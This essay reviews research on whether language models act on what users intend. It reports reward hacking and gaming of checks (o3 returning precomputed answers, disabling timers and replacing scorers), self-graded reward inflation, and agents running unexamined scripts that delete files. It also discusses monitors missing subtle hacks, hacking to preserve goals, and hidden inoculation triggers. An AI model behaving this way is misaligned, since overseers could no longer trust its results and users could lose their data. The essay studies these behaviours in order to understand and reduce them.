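The assistants in these experiments had to infer what people wanted from how they moved and built, or act without knowing. A *language model*, a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to carry out tasks, can be told what people want. Its users give it instructions, and its developers may publish documents describing the character and conduct they intend it to have. Neither the instructions nor the documents have to pass through a reward signal, so language is an out-of-band channel. It also conveys far more than a movement such as reaching for a kettle.

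Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that a task description doesn't fully determine what the user intends, and that the easiest plan that satisfies its literal wording may be one the user would have rejected. For example, a program could satisfy the wording by recognising its tests and printing the expected answers.

In an assistance game, inferring the user's intention would be enough, because the robot by definition acts on its belief about θ. But a trained network may represent the user's intention accurately, and describe it when asked, while something else determines what it does. Understanding the intention therefore doesn't guarantee that training has made the model act on it.

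### Cheating with the right answer to hand

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Ignorance could explain earlier examples. The program steering the boat that collected bonus items in a video game, for instance, had no concept of a race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that this explanation no longer holds for language models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave several models tasks in software development and AI research, and most of its examples come from OpenAI's o3.

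One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already computed the correct answer for comparison. o3's program searched through the functions then running on the computer, found that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to time the program, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

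METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one collection of tasks and roughly 30 per cent on a second. On one task in the second collection, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on the second collection because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. (On some other tasks it reliably answered that its conduct had been in line with what users wanted, so its understanding was uneven.)

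An answer given afterwards might be hindsight, since the question invites the model to look at the plan critically. OpenAI ran METR's detector on the private reasoning behind 2,752 earlier queries and gave METR 25 examples, including the 15 most suspicious. The flagged reasoning discussed the hacks in much the same way as the model's visible output did, so the plan was explicit at the time. METR also tried stating the intention more clearly by adding one of four instructions to a task, and it ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs.

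o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the task was presented as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. People who attempted METR's tasks were also paid for high scores. METR knew of only one who had done anything similar, although people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

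o3 has long been superseded, so these rates say little about current models. They do establish that a model can identify what the user wants, hear it stated again in the prompt, and still do something else.

### Guessing when it could have looked

o3's hacks raised a score. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied failures in which there was no score to gain. They tested nine models as *computer-use agents*, which operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, on 90 tasks designed to expose what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a request whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context.

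A third of the tasks were ambiguous. In one, the user says that a script in the current folder will tidy the files and asks the agent to run it, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one without opening it, which deleted all the files. In other tasks, the request contradicted itself, such as a request to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. Others became harmful only in context, such as a request to post the contents of a text file that contained a threat.

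For each attempt, another language model judged whether the agent intended to go ahead blindly and whether it fully carried out the undesired action.

| | Blind intention | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 4 showed blind intentions least often, but still did so in 63.3 per cent of tasks. Two small models had intentions as blind as the others', and carried out the fewest undesired actions, about 20 per cent, only because they were bad at using a computer.

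These figures do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced it. The judge agreed with people in 93.75 per cent of its verdicts on a sample of 48 attempts, but all 48 came from a single model.

The kitchen robot asked which drink the person wanted until it was confident enough to serve one. The agent here could have opened both scripts, or ended the task by reporting failure. Its behavior comes partly from poor understanding, since an agent that never opens the file doesn't know what it contains. But Shayegani and colleagues also saw agents whose actions departed from their own reasoning, and agents that justified an undesirable action only by saying that the user had requested it. Prompts that told the agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced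 the problem, but much of it remained.

### A model that marks its own work

Neither study controlled how the models had been trained. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, did so on a small scale. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

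- In the control version, the reward was an external measure of how good the answer was.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" version, the grade was the reward.

The last two used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the model's control over its reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the selfgrade version and 0.55 in the honest one. One model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 in the control version. On reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 in the selfgrade version and close to zero or negative in the honest one.

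The 0.55 is hard to interpret because accuracy was measured as a summary's overlap with a reference text. A good summary can use different words, so a high grade for a summary with low overlap is not always an overestimate. Comparing the versions is more informative.

Africa and Ting also prove that an optimal agent in such a setting always inflates the grade. If honest work earns at most r per step and a false grade earns 1, choosing honest work at any step loses at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. With r = 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8.

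But training can inflate the model's grades without any such calculation. After each attempt, the algorithm compares the reward with a running average of recent rewards and makes the model's output more likely if the reward was higher. Suppose the average is 0.6 and the model happens to grade itself 1.0. The surplus of 0.4 makes both that grade and the answer before it more likely next time, whether the answer was good or bad. After 500 rounds the model gives itself high marks, though nothing in the process required it to represent or pursue reward.

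Flawed rewards don't always have this effect. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes training runs in which a program could earn reward by fooling a weak checker, while a secure checker recorded whether the program was actually correct. The gap between the two checkers' results grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and EleutherAI could not produce high rates of hacking in any run it could feasibly study. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak checker missed.

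### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues in general terms that training on reward shapes a network's habits and need not give it the goal of getting reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce one by default.

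Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise and move rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since nothing has strengthened thoughts about the button. A robot that already steers towards tidy rooms can foresee that pressing the button would make it stop tidying, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

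Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, in reply to the objection that it selects for whatever gets the most reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, reaching goals and approaching red things equally. He adds that natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced people who mostly don't pursue it. He also dismisses the theorems that reinforcement learning converges on the best policy, because they assume an agent that tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

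Turner was unsure of parts of this view. He thought a capable agent would probably care about reward a little, and a later note limits the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, like the one Africa and Ting used.

A host of the podcast Hear This Idea put Turner's argument to Michael Cohen, whose case for reward tampering opened this discussion. Cohen found it hard to believe that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. In his example, an agent that meets one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. He thought part of the disagreement was verbal. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win. He prefers his wording because it shows how strong a built-in bias the program must have towards that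 one explanation of its reward.

Cohen considers evolution a slow and crude form of selection. It selects human traits only through the lives of people who have them, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough to affect which traits survive. A training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations in which an old habit stops earning reward, and correct the habit before they occur. He expects future algorithms to discard less rewarding policies much faster than evolution has. He concedes that poor selection, with large gaps between updates, could produce something that doesn't maximise reward in any meaningful sense.

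An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose one policy does the task and another seeks reward, and that training, much simplified, multiplies the odds in favour of a policy by e^0.1 for each unit of reward it earns beyond the other. If both earn the same in every episode, the odds never change, as Turner says. But suppose that in one episode in a thousand the task is too hard and the scorer has a flaw, so that the reward seeker earns 1 and the other policy earns 0. After 100,000 episodes the reward seeker is 100 units ahead, and the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

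This result supports Cohen less than it appears to, because a third policy, which does the task and habitually uses that particular flaw, would have earned the same 100 units. Training therefore favours it just as much. To separate this habit from the general pursuit of reward, the flaws have to keep changing, so that a policy does well only if it works out each time where the reward comes from. The answer therefore depends on how varied the training is, and developers are training models on increasingly varied tasks.

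Language models also raise a difficulty that Turner noted in 2022 he had not yet analysed. His robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, tests and scoring before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already produce such thoughts, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them like any others.

Researchers also exert selection pressure from outside the algorithm. *Reward is the optimization target*, a reply to Turner, observes that the researchers who design these methods are trying to build systems that maximise reward. One commenter agreed that the point was worth making but thought this pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

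*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target that guides an agent's actions from a measure of success that guides its learning. Once training stops, only the target still guides the agent. METR's results fit this distinction, because o3 cheated in tests where its scores earned it no reward. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned in training that presumably resembled the tests.

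De Font Reaulx gives a more hopeful account in slides from 2026, treating reward, as Russell does, as evidence of what is valuable. A manufactured reward would then be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. But the algorithm that Africa and Ting used could not discount any reward. Every reward was manufactured from the model's own grade, and the algorithm still trained the model on it.

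### Motives that look alike in training

Good conduct in training cannot show whether a model pursues an intention it understands, for much the same reason that past rewards could not separate the box from the camera. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen considered whether it is more natural for a model to learn to do what the supervisor hopes for or to do whatever maximises reward. The table adds two more possible lessons and shows how a model might treat a programming task.

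| What governs the choice | Sound test | Flawed test, cheating sure to be caught | Flawed test, nobody checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user intends | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| The score | Does the task | Does the task | Cheats |
| A goal of its own that training might alter | Does the task | Does the task | Cheats if a low score would lead to changes |
| Habits that earned reward before | Does the task | Depends on past training | Depends on past training |

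If every test in training is sound, all four models do the same thing, so a perfect record doesn't show which motive a model has. The third row comes from METR, which warns that a model with the wrong goals might hack to keep training from removing those goals.

Cheating doesn't reveal the model's motive either, because it is compatible with every row except the first. OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation, and METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. We would expect this if Cohen's argument were right, but also if the agents had formed a habit of studying scorers because it had worked before.

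A model can also have mixed motives. Suppose it values each plan at (1 − w) times what the plan is worth to the user, plus w times the score, and that cheating is worth 0 to the user and scores 1 on every task. On an easy task, honest work is worth 1 to the user and scores 1, so the model works honestly for any w below 1. On a very hard task, honest work is worth 0.1 and scores 0.1, so the model cheats whenever w is above 0.1. A model with w = 0.5 would pass every easy test and cheat on every hard one, so we can infer almost nothing about w from honest work on easy tasks.

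METR cautions that punishing the cheating a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Suppose an undetected hack earns a reward of 1, a detected one −1, and honest work 0.6. If the monitor catches nine in ten blatant hacks, a blatant hack earns −0.8 on average and training discourages it. If it catches only one in ten subtle hacks, a subtle hack earns 0.8 on average and training reinforces it more than honest work. METR would rather have developers use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fix them. This removes the reward for the hack, but it only works for flaws that somebody finds.

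### Telling the model what the training rewards

Developers who can't make the feedback match their intention can use *inoculation prompting*, which changes the instructions to match the feedback. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. One setting used programming problems whose solutions all cheated by returning the value needed to pass the visible test. A model trained to imitate these solutions ordinarily learns to cheat. Wichers and colleagues added a sentence to each training prompt asking for code that works only on the provided test and fails on other inputs, then left the sentence out when they used the model.

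The resulting model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than one trained without the added sentence. With two of the four wordings tested, it did better than the model had before training, even though every solution it imitated was a cheat. It presumably learned from those solutions how to write code in the right format.

The other settings gave broadly similar results. Wichers and colleagues reduced a model's reliance on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, its agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and its rudeness in online arguments. The instruction's wording mattered. For the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

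*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the effect as a kind of explaining away. For a response y to a request x, it compares how likely the untrained model is to give that response with and without the added instruction:

A = log P(y | x, instruction) − log P(y | x, neutral prompt)

The larger A is, the less the model has left to learn from training. Suppose 90 per cent of the training solutions cheat. If the model would cheat 1 per cent of the time under a neutral prompt, training has to raise the log-probability of cheating by log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5. If the instruction alone makes it cheat half the time, training has to raise the log-probability by only log(0.9/0.5), or 0.6. The instruction accounts for the other 3.9, which is A, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

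If this explanation is right, instructions that produce more of the bad behaviour beforehand should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat beforehand, yet some still protected it, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training of its commercial model Claude Opus 4.6. It also cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. In the experiments of Wichers and colleagues, models learned only by imitating fixed examples.

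Africa and Holmes measured how often three larger models cheated on new programming problems after training with a version of the method that mixes in examples of good conduct. The table shows the results for each model. In the last column, the prompt contained the training instruction or a similar one.

| Model | Trained without inoculation | Trained with it, no instruction in use | Trained with it, instruction typed back |
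|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

Some of the improvement in the middle column may be due to the good examples. The last column shows that the models were still able and willing to cheat, and that the wording of the prompt determined whether they did. Gemma would have cheated 96.9 per cent of the time if asked before any training, so obedience explains its whole figure. Results were weaker elsewhere. Qwen's agreement with users' wrong answers fell from 29.8 to 17.7 per cent, and OLMo's hardly fell at all.

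To stop users from typing the instruction back, Africa and Holmes replaced it with an invented word. They taught a model the word's meaning while holding the rest of the model fixed, used the word as the entire instruction in training, and then removed it from the vocabulary. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction had made 32 per cent of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions harmful, compared with 0.1 per cent with the invented word. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it. An automated search with access to a model's internal numbers recovered much of the behaviour in Gemma, about half in OLMo and none in Qwen.

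They also cite a finding that sentences resembling the training instruction can trigger the bad behaviour even when those sentences mean the opposite. A model that cheats after reading a sentence forbidding it to cheat is responding to the sentence's wording rather than its meaning. Stating an intention in training can therefore change what a model learns without teaching it to act on intentions.

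*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with the kind of evaluation they received, so that the model can learn how weak feedback relates to the conduct that stricter evaluation would call for. This is meant to preserve more of the feedback's meaning than inoculation, which tries to keep the flawed part of the feedback from affecting the model in normal use. The paper offers two deliberately small experiments as initial evidence that such labels can steer behaviour.

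### The inference has to govern the choice

In an assistance game, the agent's conclusion about what the principal wants has to determine what the agent does. This requirement is easy to overlook because the mathematics meets it automatically. Training on reward doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met, since it strengthens whatever came before a high reward, and an accurate reading of the user's intention is only one possible cause of that reward.

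Designers can test whether a model acts on its understanding of the user's intention by changing one thing at a time. The model's behaviour should change if they change only what the user wants. It should stay the same if they change only what the scorer rewards, unless the new scoring tells the model something about what the user wants. METR's added instructions were a partial test of the first kind, since they made the intention plainer without changing the scorer, and o3 kept hacking. Passing both tests would be better evidence than good behaviour alone, but only for situations like those tested, and a model that recognised the tests might pass for some reason other than pursuing the user's intention.
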